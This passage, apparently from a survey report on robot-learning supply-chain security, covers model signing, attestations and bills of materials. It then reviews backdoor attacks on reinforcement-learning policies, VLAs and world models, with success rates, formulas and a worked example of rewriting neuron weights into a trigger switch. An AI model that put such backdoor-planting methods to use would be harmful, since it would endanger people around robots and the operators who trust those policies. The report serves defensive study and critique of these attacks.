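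A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that one scanning company had flagged, and found 3,757 (22.1%) in at least one open-source project. In a closer study of 1,156 Python files, none of the recurring patterns of use included a check on where the model came from. Some of the flagged models are probably harmless, given the false alarms that Digregorio and colleagues found.

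All of these scanners search for unwanted code or suspicious network structure. The backdoored robot-arm model in *BadVLA* had the same architecture as the original and differed only in its weights. If it were stored as safetensors, the scanners would find nothing, and a "Safe" label would be accurate for the file but could mislead users into thinking the robot was safe to run with it.

### Hashes and signatures

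The simplest way to tell whether a file has changed is to compare hashes. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A publisher lists the hash, and the integrator recomputes it after downloading the file. But an attacker who has taken over the page that lists the hash can replace both the hash and the file. Integrators can guard against later changes by recording the hashes of the files they tested and having the robot refuse anything else. That would stop the repository takeovers described earlier from affecting a product already in use.

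A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher's software computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, packages the signature with the certificate or public key needed to check it. Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, so Sigstore can use short-lived keys tied to the signer's login. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. An attacker who steals the login can still sign files, but this leaves a log entry that the real owner can find.

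OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has adapted this method to models. Its Model Signing format covers a list of hashes, one for each file in a model's folder. To use it, the integrator checks three things:

1. The signature on the list is valid.
2. The signer is the publisher the integrator expected. A look-alike account can produce a perfectly valid signature under its own name.
3. Every file that the controller will load is on the list and matches its hash.

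The third check is easy to get wrong. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that surround a model. Publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, so an attacker can still change those other files. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at the time of use stops the attack completely, but open model hubs rarely do this. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting did not settle which files a model's hash should cover. For the H1 policy, the hash would need to cover at least the exported network, env.yaml and any code that comes with them.

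Adoption of signing has been slow. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on its website to verify signatures. Both findings predate the OpenSSF format, which NVIDIA now uses to sign the models in its NGC catalogue. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking these signatures at download is still a manual step. An automatic check exists for data-centre servers. A robot needs an equivalent in the process that loads the policy, because a single check on an engineer's laptop cannot detect later changes to the file.

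### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular key or login signed the files, and that the files have not changed since. The policy may still behave badly. For example, if a hired training firm plants a backdoor in a policy and then signs it, every signature check will pass.

Developers often quantise large models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that they fit on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the original developer's signature covers the full model, while users run the quantised version, which usually comes from somebody else. Anyone who converts a model can add a backdoor and still give the file a valid signature of their own.

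One remedy is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of language models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 they could assess included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for describing the computer and software used.

That zero overstates the difficulty, because the files were often reproducible. In a trial on four repositories, researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Better record-keeping would solve much of the problem. But even an exact match shows only that the conversion was done as claimed. If the original weights contained a backdoor, the reproduced file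 will contain it too.

The study covered language models, but robot policies go through similar conversions. When a third party offers a lab's walking policy as an ONNX file, the lab's signature on its checkpoint does not apply to that file. An integrator who has the signed checkpoint can export their own ONNX file instead of relying on the third party's.

### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. The SLSA framework, which Vyas and colleagues used to trace a policy through its supply chain, defines a format for attestations. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* lists what the format records: who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables (settings of the computer that ran it), and the hashes of everything the build depended on. For a walking policy, useful entries would include the versions of the simulator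 and training library, the reward settings, and the hash of any checkpoint that training started from.

Ideally, the build system writes the attestation itself, so that the person who started the training cannot quietly change it. An integrator could then reject a policy whose training began from an unknown checkpoint, which a signature on the finished file would not reveal. However, the attestation would not reveal malicious code in the training library, because it would record only the library's hash. If someone later discovered the code, the recorded hashes would show which policies needed replacing.

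### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two main formats, both now formal standards: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Ordinary software lists have no natural place for training data or a base model, so both formats have gained fields for AI. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), few organisations use them, partly because the tools are immature and keeping the lists up to date takes manual work. AIBoMGen produces a signed list during training, while the information is still available first-hand.

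A bill of materials generated after a model is published can contain only what the publisher chose to disclose. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. Basic fields such as the model's name were always present, but the section on training, evaluation and limitations was only 19.5% complete on average. About 39% of the lists named a training dataset, and 25% gave any training settings. Because the researchers generated the lists themselves, the figures measure how much information publishers provide, not how many keep a bill of materials. The score also counts filled-in fields without checking whether the entries are true.

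For an integrator, a bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 fine-tuned models back to flagged ones through the base-model labels that publishers had added. If a robot maker had fine-tuned one of the flagged models without recording which one, it could not use a warning about that model to identify which of its robots were affected.

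## Backdoors planted while a policy is being trained

A policy can have valid signatures and build records and still have been tampered with during training. In reinforcement learning, observations, actions and rewards pass between a simulator, a learning library and sometimes other policies. The network learns from the data these components supply, so an attacker who controls one of them can influence what the network learns.

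### How a changed reward teaches a second behaviour

Kiourti and colleagues published TrojDRL, the usual baseline for later attacks, in 2020. According to Liu and colleagues in *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker adds a coloured block to some of the images the policy sees during training and changes the rewards for those images to favour a chosen action. The usual learning algorithm then trains the policy to take that action when the block is present and to play the game properly when it isn't. One network can learn both behaviours because the block makes the two situations easy to tell apart.

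The size of the altered reward matters. Let Q(s, a) be the return the policy can expect after taking action a in state s. If the attacker adds a fixed bonus c for taking the target action a⁺ when the trigger is present, the policy will come to prefer a⁺ only where

$$Q(s,a^{+})+c>\max_{a\neq a^{+}}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose that turning towards a wall reduces a robot's future return by 8. If an attacker adds a bonus of 5 for turning when the trigger appears, the policy still earns more by ignoring the trigger. A bonus of 50 would be enough to make it turn, but would stand out in the training log of a task whose rewards are normally between −1 and 1 per step.

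SleeperNets and Q-Incept, both from 2024, address these two problems. SleeperNets adjusts the altered rewards to the returns the policy is getting, instead of using one constant. Q-Incept keeps the altered rewards within the task's normal range. It estimates which actions led to high returns and rewrites the training record so that the target action seems to have produced them. Both attacks come with proofs that if the learning algorithm finds the best policy for the tampered data, that policy will take the target action when the trigger appears and still do its normal job. TrojDRL has no such guarantee, so it may work on one task and fail on another.

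Real training stops short of the best policy, so the proofs don't show how well an attack works in practice. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the attacks on four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of training steps. When the trigger appeared, policies attacked with SleeperNets took the target action every time, compared with at least 99.2% of the time for Q-Incept and between 88.2% and 98.6% for TrojDRL. But the paper also adapted SleeperNets to three simulated bodies with continuous actions, where it succeeded at most 7.5% of the time.

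### The access these attacks need

An attacker can alter each training step as it happens or edit recorded episodes afterwards. Editing recorded episodes lets the attacker see how an episode turned out before changing it, but usually requires deeper access to the training machine.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Adds the trigger and changes rewards, and in one version actions, as each step happens | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions in the running program |
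| BadRL | Does much the same, but at a small number of selected steps | As for TrojDRL |
| SleeperNets | Adds the trigger and changes rewards in recorded episodes | The stored training data, often through malware that can alter the machine's memory |
| Q-Incept | Also changes which actions the record shows | As for SleeperNets |
| BackdooRL | Builds the policy by having it imitate recordings that the attacker made | The whole training job |

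Liu and colleagues object that anyone with this much access would not need a backdoor. The objection is fair for an intruder, who could steal the policy or replace the finished file. It is weaker for a hired training firm or a cloud provider, whose legitimate access ends on delivery. Open sabotage would probably show up in the integrator's acceptance tests, but a backdoor would let the firm, or anyone it told about the trigger, cause a failure months later. An integrator that outsources training therefore still has reason to worry about these attacks, although the evidence for them comes from games and simulations.

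### A tampered training library

With TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues move an attack like TrojDRL into a software library. They alter the rollout buffer, the component that holds observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them to update the network. The malicious buffer puts a white mark in the corner of a tiny share of the images and changes the accompanying rewards to favour one action, but handles everything else normally. The attacker only has to get the altered buffer into a library that the integrator installs, and does not need access to the integrator's computers.

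In tests on six Atari games, the buffer altered at most 0.025% of the samples, or about 20,000 of the 80 million steps in each run. The attack success rate, again measured by matching actions, was 97.2% on Pong, 96.7% on Seaquest and 100% on Beam Rider, but 29.9% on Breakout, 31.3% on Qbert and 23.5% on Space Invaders. Breakout has four possible actions, so a policy choosing at random would match the attacker's choice 25% of the time. The attacker had little control over the policy's actions in Breakout and Qbert, but the trigger still lowered the Breakout score by 41% and the Qbert score by 71%.

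When no trigger was present, the tampered policies kept between 76% and 100% of normal performance. The largest loss, 24% on Seaquest, might make a developer suspicious, but the developer might also attribute it to an unlucky training run.

The low success rates may come more from the test settings than from the use of a library. Vyas and colleagues found similar rates for TrojDRL itself, 26.9% on Breakout and 32.9% on Qbert. Rathbun and colleagues measured 98.5% and 88.2% for TrojDRL on the same two games, but they used a different learning algorithm from the one used for TrojanentRL and put the trigger in a share of training steps at least twelve times as large. A malicious library could presumably insert the trigger that often too, at a greater risk of discovery.

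The backdoor comes from the library, so it returns whenever someone trains with that library again, even if they start from scratch or change the network's design. Vyas and colleagues did not run TrojanentRL against any defence, but they conclude that it is "completely robust" against every defence that uses retraining or fine-tuning. Their conclusion depends on the defender retraining with the same compromised code.

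The assumption is realistic for a developer who has no reason to suspect the library, but the conclusion depends on it. If the defender retrains from scratch with a clean library, the new weights come from untampered data and the backdoor is gone. If the defender fine-tunes the infected policy with a clean library, the backdoor may survive in the weights, as the next section explains. Fine-tuning could also add a backdoor to a clean base model if an integrator uses an infected library to adapt it to a new robot. The argument doesn't cover defences that filter the policy's inputs without retraining it. Vyas and colleagues have shown that defenders cannot rely on retraining while they still use the compromised component.

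An integrator risks this attack by installing library updates automatically or by using an unofficial copy of a library that is advertised as giving better results. Vyas and colleagues point to two real compromises of ordinary software. In one, a malicious package called torchtriton on Python's public package index took precedence over a genuine PyTorch component. The other was the backdoor found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Neither involved reinforcement learning, and the evidence for TrojanentRL comes only from games. Pinning each library to a known hash protects only against tampering that happens after the hash was recorded.

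### A training partner that loses on purpose

SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor), the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, turns a downloaded training partner against the policy that trains with it, the victim. The partner makes only legal moves and switches between four states:

1. Winning: the partner plays normally. From time to time, at random, it switches to triggering.
2. Triggering: the partner makes the trigger moves. In the main tests, it did nothing for four steps in a row.
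3. Observing: the partner resumes normal play while a small detector network infers the victim's actions from changes on the screen. If the victim makes the moves the attacker wants, the partner switches to rewarding. Otherwise it goes back to winning.
4. Rewarding: the partner follows a policy trained to lose as quickly as possible. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the opponent's fist. Once the victim has gained a set amount of reward, the partner returns to normal play.

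The victim therefore earns real rewards for responding to the trigger, under an unaltered reward function. The detector also needs no special access, and it identified the victim's actions with more than 99.5% accuracy in all three games tested.

Liu and colleagues report that 3% corruption was enough to produce a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's return by 80%. The 3% is the set probability of starting a trigger during training. The peak success rate, 91.3%, comes from Boxing with an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier frames. With the same learning algorithm, a network given only the last ten frames reached 35.0%. On Pong, success ranged from 31% to 48%.

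The victim's return falls further when the opponent uses the trigger more often after training. In the most successful Boxing test, the victim's average return was 82.6 without triggers and 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its steps on them. It fell to 13.1, a drop of 84%, only when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on triggers, at moments chosen by another trained network. An attacker trying to cause a collision might need only one well-timed trigger, but these experiments did not test that.

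The attack was also easier to detect than Liu and colleagues suggest when they argue that a developer would struggle to tell an attacked training run from a clean one. Their comparison across all three games used a 1% trigger setting, at which the backdoor worked about a third of the time on Pong. The Pong policy's return against a normal opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3% setting and to 12.2 at 5%. In a simple simulated pushing task with continuous actions, the backdoor worked 78% of the time at the 3% setting, but the average return without any trigger worsened from −24.4 to −42.7. A developer who also trained a policy with a trusted partner would probably notice a gap that large.

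Further training against normal opponents removed only part of the backdoor. In the game Surround, 128,000 additional steps lowered the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

SCAB has been demonstrated only in games and simple simulated control. An integrator would be exposed to it if they downloaded training partners and ran the code that came with them. The attack needs this code because the partner has to track its reward and switch between policies, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is slightly more than an ordinary network can do. Developers could block the attack in its present form by accepting only weights for a network they designed themselves. A policy that trains alone, like the Go1's, is not exposed.

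### An untrusted simulator

However, the Go1 policy learned in a simulator that other people wrote. Rathbun and colleagues introduce Daze, an attack that assumes the simulator's developer is malicious. Many simulators only receive actions and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward. With these simulators, the attacker can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know what task the policy is learning.

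The simulator can still carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. In a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy responds with something very close to the target action, the simulator returns the same scene without the trigger and training continues normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for the next n steps, where

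$$n=\lceil k\,\lVert a-a^{+}\rVert_{\infty}\rceil$$

The double bars stand for the largest difference between the chosen action and the target in any one component, and k, which was 8 in the main tests, sets the length of the punishment. Suppose the target is −1 for every motor. If the motor command furthest from the target is −0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the next four actions are random. If it is +1, the difference is 2 and the next sixteen actions are random. Random movements lose reward in almost any task, so the policy learns to choose the target action when the trigger appears, whatever the user's reward function is.

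Rathbun and colleagues prove two results about a slightly idealised version of Daze. They assume that acting at random is never part of the best way to do the task, which is reasonable for a robot that has to stay upright. They first prove that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. They then prove that such a policy is also optimal in the original task, because a policy that always takes the target action when triggered is never made to act at random, and without those random actions the tampered simulator behaves like the original. As with SleeperNets, the proofs apply to optimal policies, which real training may not reach.

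In three simulated control tasks, when the trigger was present, every component of the trained policies' actions came within 0.2 of the target between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the random actions took up another 0.2% to 2%. The length of the punishment, k, had a large effect. In the hopping robot task, reducing k from 8 to 1 lowered the success rate from around 90% to between 25% and 40%.

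The trigger in those three tasks was an extra number added to the observation, which a real robot would not have. Two other tasks used camera images and are better evidence. In one, a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot2, has to let another robot cross an intersection before driving on. In the other, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger in both tasks was a plus-shaped object in front of the depth camera. In simulation, the attack success rate was 92.3% at the intersection and 93.2% for the ball-carrying robot. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies performed on average 5% and 11% worse than clean policies, respectively.

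Rathbun and colleagues then ran the policies on the physical robots, using a piece of foam hung from the ceiling as the trigger. The TurtleBot2 drove into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time anyone had triggered a reinforcement-learning backdoor on a physical robot. They provided videos and recorded speeds over two runs of each task, but gave no success rate for the physical robots. They had also made the rooms and the simulations as alike as they could. The demonstration shows that a backdoor learned in simulation can work on a real machine, but not how often it would work in an ordinary workplace.

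An integrator risks the Daze attack by training in a closed-source simulator from an unfamiliar supplier, installing an add-on that sits between the policy and the simulator, or renting a training service. Testing the finished policy in a second simulator would reveal the backdoor only if the trigger happened to appear there. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators so that developers can inspect the code. They acknowledge that inspection can fail, because developers routinely add sensor noise and random disturbances to make policies more robust, and an attacker could disguise Daze as one of these additions.

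### Altered recordings for a world model

Robot developers also buy or download recordings of people operating robots by remote control (teleoperation). Some now use a world model to generate additional training examples from these recordings. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier who makes small changes to the video frames. The recorded behaviour is safe, and a policy trained directly on the recordings would be safe too. The changes take effect only when the developer feeds the frames to a world model.

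One version of the attack targets world models that generate a video of a robot carrying out a written instruction from a starting image. The attacker adjusts the image until the model processes a harmless instruction as it would a dangerous one. This requires white-box access, which Rathbun and colleagues consider realistic because most developers are likely to use a public world model. They tested the attack on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which they had fine-tuned on simulated arm tasks. They tried to make it generate videos of dangerous actions, such as a robot putting a metal grater on a plate meant for the microwave.

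The attack worked best when the camera position differed slightly from the one in the fine-tuning data and the user's instruction was vague. Under those conditions, it succeeded in all 20 videos with a toy-box scene containing a gun and in 90% of those with a cereal box near a stove, but in only 5% of those with a bottle of oil. With a familiar camera position and a specific instruction, it never succeeded for six of the nine objects. A developer can write specific instructions, but may find it hard to guarantee conditions less favourable to the attack because a malicious supplier chooses the scene and the camera position.

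No robot policy learned from these videos. Rathbun and colleagues found that the generated robots sometimes grasped objects in impossible ways, and that the software that infers robot actions from the videos was too inaccurate on the new scenes. They call the result a proof of concept for VLAs. This version of the attack can do little more than spoil some of the data until the generated data is good enough to train a policy on.

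Another version targets world models that predict the next state from an action and so can replace a simulator. The attacker alters the starting images so that the predictions break down unless the policy chooses the target action. As in Daze, the policy does badly in training when it ignores the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues trained policies for a simple navigation task inside the world model DINO-WM, with 5% of the starting images altered. When tested in the original simulator, the policies headed for a corner if the trigger was present and performed as well as clean policies without it.

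A different world model, r2Dreamer, was harder to exploit. It kept producing plausible predictions from altered images, so the researchers had to add another objective to the attack and alter 25% of the data. A data supplier could not rely on one method for every model, and would need to know or guess which model the customer uses.

The complete attack, from altered images to a backdoored policy, has worked only in simulation. An integrator would be exposed if it bought teleoperation data from an outside supplier and expanded it with a public world model. The purchased recordings show a robot behaving safely, so the integrator would have to check the generated data as well, which was difficult to automate in these experiments. The researchers had another AI model label some of the generated videos, but it correctly labelled only 10% of those in which the robot picked up a fork, so they labelled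 all the videos by hand.

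## Backdoors planted in finished weights and their survival through fine-tuning

An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished policy without interfering with its training. Vyas and colleagues demonstrate this with InfrectroRL, which needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics card instead of hours or days. The attacker takes a published policy, changes a small number of its weights and uploads the result under a similar name. It is harder for the attacker to know whether the change will survive when a user trains the policy further.

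### Turning neurons into a switch

A typical neuron in a policy network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise it passes on zero. InfrectroRL takes over one neuron in each layer. In the first layer, the attacker picks a neuron at random and makes three changes:

1. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero for every input outside the trigger, so that nothing else in the observation affects it.
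2. The attacker chooses the trigger's values. Where the remaining weight is positive, the trigger uses the highest value that input can take, and elsewhere the lowest.
3. The attacker makes the remaining weights large and sets the bias so that the trigger gives a small positive total. Anything much different from the trigger then gives a negative total.

Suppose the trigger covers three inputs that range from 0 to 1. Their weights are 50, −50 and 50, the trigger values are 1, 0 and 1, and the bias is −99. The trigger gives

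$$50(1)-50(0)+50(1)-99=1$$

and the neuron switches on. An observation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) looks similar but gives 45 − 5 + 45 − 99 = −14, so the neuron stays off.

The switch turns on only if the three inputs miss the trigger values by less than 0.02 in total. In an ordinary digital image, with 255 steps between black and white, that is at most five steps across all three pixels. An attacker who writes pixels directly into the image can be that accurate, but one who holds a printed pattern in front of a camera probably can't. Smaller weights would make the switch more tolerant. With weights of 2, −2 and 2 and a bias of −3, the trigger still gives 1 and the similar observation gives 0.4, which also turns the neuron on. But more ordinary observations would then set it off by accident.

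In each later layer, the attacker picks a neuron connected to the previous switch neuron and makes it amplify the signal. If two layers each multiplied the signal by 10, the 1 in the example would become 100. The attacker then sets the output weights so that this signal favours the target action and suppresses all the others. The policy then takes the target action regardless of the rest of the observation.

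### The bound on lost performance

Without the trigger, all the switch neurons output zero. The tampered policy then behaves like the original with one neuron removed from each layer, and it loses only what those neurons used to contribute. Vyas and colleagues derive an upper limit on this loss:

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_p)|\le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

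Here J and γ are the expected return and discount factor defined earlier, π is the original policy, π_p is the version with the connections removed, and r_max is the largest reward per step. δ is an upper bound on how much the removal changes the next-state probabilities, and σ measures the random variation in the policy's actions. B grows with the size of the removed weights, so the tampering is hardest to notice when the attacker takes over connections that mattered little.

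The bound is a poor guide to how large the loss will be. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and r_max, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100 r_max, so its loss can't exceed that either. If δ is 0.01, the first term alone allows a loss of 198 r_max.

The proof also assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Vyas and colleagues say that it extends easily to more layers but not to convolutional ones, which image-processing policies usually have. The proof disconnects one input from the whole hidden layer, whereas the attack takes over one neuron. The claim that the attack leaves normal performance largely intact is therefore better supported by the experiments than by the theorem.

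### Results on six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL on six Atari games, using 150 test episodes. The attack success rate is again the share of actions in triggered episodes that match the attacker's choice.

| Game | Clean performance | Attack success rate | Drop in score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Qbert | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
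| Space Invaders | 100% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Seaquest | 87.3% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Beam Rider | 94.4% | 100% | 75.6% |

This is far more reliable than the malicious training library from the same paper, which forced the chosen action only about 30% of the time on Breakout and Qbert. A user who knew the original Qbert policy's score might notice the 15% loss. InfrectroRL also got past two defences, BIRD and SHINE, which a later section covers.

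The researchers tested this only on game-playing policies, which chose from a short list of controls, and they wrote the trigger's white pixels directly into the image. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a shift in sensor readings could act as the trigger on a robot, but they did not test this. To trigger a backdoor in a walking policy like the Go1's, an attacker would have to push several of the 48 readings to extreme values at once, which might also disrupt an untampered policy.

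They also did not test how ordinary fine-tuning by a user affects the switch. It might survive. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, and while a switch neuron is firmly off, small changes in its weights have no effect. Training on trigger-free data would therefore not change the switch. But many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, and the switch in the example has little margin. If its weights shrank by 1% while the bias stayed at −99, the trigger would no longer turn it on.

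### Modules that fine-tuning barely changes

People who download a VLA usually fine-tune it, which is a problem for BadVLA, the attack described at the start of the report. BadVLA's attacker controls the training process and uses two phases of training to change how the model represents scenes that contain the trigger, without altering the recorded actions. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only alter the base model before its release. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean data that the attacker never sees.

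Their attack, INFUSE, starts by finding out which parts of a VLA change during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean version of OpenVLA on several sets of tasks and compared each module before and after, using three measures:

- the average change in its weights
- the same change, giving more importance to weights that strongly affect the training error
- the change in the module's internal signals when it received the same inputs

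During fine-tuning, the vision network, the language model and the layer that connects them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which produces the movements, and the module that reads the robot's joint positions. This is plausible because a model moved to a new robot has to learn new movements but can recognise a mug much as before.

The researchers then froze the modules that change most and trained only the stable ones. The training data mixed normal demonstrations with demonstrations of the wrong behaviour in scenes containing a trigger object, such as a blue mug. They recorded the latter from scratch instead of editing individual frames, so the movements were smooth and physically possible.

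The backdoor's survival depended heavily on which modules the researchers trained on the poisoned data. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, the simulated arm tasks, the average attack success rate was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable modules, 42.2% when they had trained the whole model, and 10.8% when they had trained only the modules that change most.

The test somewhat favored the attacker, because the measurements used to choose the modules came partly from the same LIBERO task sets on which the simulated users later fine-tuned. Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to the users' data. The pattern probably holds for other tasks, and the attack also worked on SpatialVLA after the user fine-tuned it on a different dataset. Still, the paper's claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning goes further than these experiments support.

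Testing the released INFUSE model with the right trigger would reveal its backdoor. The same test would not detect BadBone, an attack on vision models, because its backdoor becomes active only after the user has adapted the model. The BadBone experiments did not involve robot policies.

### What the INFUSE success rates measure

After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, 91.7% for SpatialVLA on SimplerEnv (another set of simulated arm tasks) and 79.8% for OpenVLA on a physical Franka arm. BadVLA's rates in the same tests were 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6%. Zhou and colleagues calculate attack success rate with the formula from *BadVLA* given earlier.

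On the Franka arm, one task was to pick up an object and put it in a box. The untampered model succeeded 18% of the time whether or not the trigger object was present. The INFUSE model also succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger, but only 2% of the time with it. The formula gives

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{18}\right)\cdot\frac{18}{18}=0.889$$

An attack success rate of 88.9% therefore describes a fall in task success from 18% to 2%. The underlying success rates are clearer, so the table below lists them. Each row is an average over three or four tasks or task sets, measured after clean fine-tuning.

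| Model and setting | Untampered, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 87.1% | 62.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 88.5% | 48.6% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% | 21.9% |
| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 28.0% | 19.0% |

The LIBERO results are the most convincing because the models were good at those tasks to begin with. In those tests, BadVLA's trigger still lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points after clean fine-tuning.

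This formula measures lost task success, so an arm that froze would score as highly as one that made the attacker's chosen movements. INFUSE's 95.3% is therefore not comparable with InfrectroRL's 99% to 100%, which counts the actions the attacker chose.

The physical demonstration shows that an attacker may need only an everyday object to trigger a backdoor at the time of use. In one test, the robot was instructed to knock over the leftmost plastic water bottle. It did this when there was no blue mug in the scene and consistently failed when there was one. Anyone who places a blue mug in the scene could activate this backdoor, even by accident.

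### A backdoor that fine-tuning mostly removed

TrojanTO, by Dai and colleagues, attacks the Decision Transformer and two related designs. These policies predict the next action from a sequence of recent states, actions and targets for the total remaining reward. They learn by copying recordings, so changing the rewards had almost no effect on the backdoor. TrojanTO instead alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the weights until the trigger reliably produces the target action. It needs only 0.3% of the recordings.

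Dai and colleagues count an attack as successful if, at a single triggered step in an episode, every component of the action falls within a set distance of the target. Across six simulated tasks and the three designs, the attack success rate averaged 71.9% and clean performance averaged 91.4%. The results varied widely. For the Decision Transformer, the attack succeeded every time on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but only 29.6% of the time on a maze task.

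A single trigger can also affect more than one action. In a modified version of the attack, one trigger made a simulated walker repeat the target action for up to 15 steps. The effect ends when the reading containing the trigger drops out of the policy's memory, which covers fewer than 20 steps.

Clean fine-tuning was the most effective of the five defences tested. On HalfCheetah, fine-tuning on ten clean recordings for a tenth of the original training steps reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, with little loss of normal performance. This is limited evidence for fine-tuning, because the test used only one target action and one random seed, and the policy's triggered actions stayed close to the target even after they no longer counted as successful attacks.

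TrojanTO does not try to find weights that fine-tuning will leave unchanged, which may be why it did worse than INFUSE. Differences in how success was measured could also explain part of the gap. A robot arm that fails to make the exact movement the attacker chose may still drop what it is carrying, and only INFUSE's measure would count that as a successful attack.

### Poisoned world models and newly trained controllers

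*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a new controller from scratch can fail to protect an integrator from backdoors if the controller learns inside a downloaded world model. The attacker controls only the world model's checkpoint. The user supplies clean data, chooses the task and trains the controller, and the trigger never appears during these steps.

The world model converts each camera image into an internal state. The attacker picks one such state, the anchor, from among those that a controller would normally visit. The attacker then trains the world model so that:

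1. Any image containing the trigger is converted into the anchor state.
2. From the anchor, the target action leads back to the anchor.
3. From the anchor, any other action leads to a bad state, and no action leads out of it.

The user's controller trains on futures predicted by the world model. In those futures, the target action is the only safe choice at the anchor state, so the controller learns to take it there. The trained controller still uses the world model's image encoder. When the trigger appears in front of the camera, the encoder maps the image to the anchor state, and the controller takes the target action. The attacker does not need to know the user's reward function.

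The attack was tested on DreamerV3, a published world-model method, with simulated bodies. On a two-legged walking task, the controller trained in the poisoned model scored 961 without the trigger, compared with 958 for one trained in a clean model. With the trigger, it scored 42, and all six joints followed the target action. The trigger had no effect on a controller trained in a clean model. The attack was easier to notice on a four-legged body, where the score without the trigger was 519 instead of 697.

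The attacker had less control when the user chose a different task from the one the attacker had planned for. In one test, the researchers poisoned the world model for walking, and the user trained the controller to run. Four of the six joints followed the attacker's target and the other two moved the opposite way, but the running score still fell from 445 to 40.

A second version of the attack targets planners, which need no trained controller. The planner tries many action sequences in the world model, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and searches again around them. The attacker trains the world model against an imitation of the planner until the search settles on the target action. In four simulated tasks, the planner's success rate was 67% to 87% without the trigger and 1% to 29% with it. On the arm-reaching task, the attack still worked after the user changed how many sequences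 the planner tried and how often it searched.

All these results come from simulation. The triggers were changes to the camera image or to the colour of the simulated body, and the researchers did not test physical triggers such as printed patterns. World models of this kind are still small enough for a research laboratory to train its own, so the risk depends on whether people start downloading them as they now download VLAs.

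### Compromised language planners

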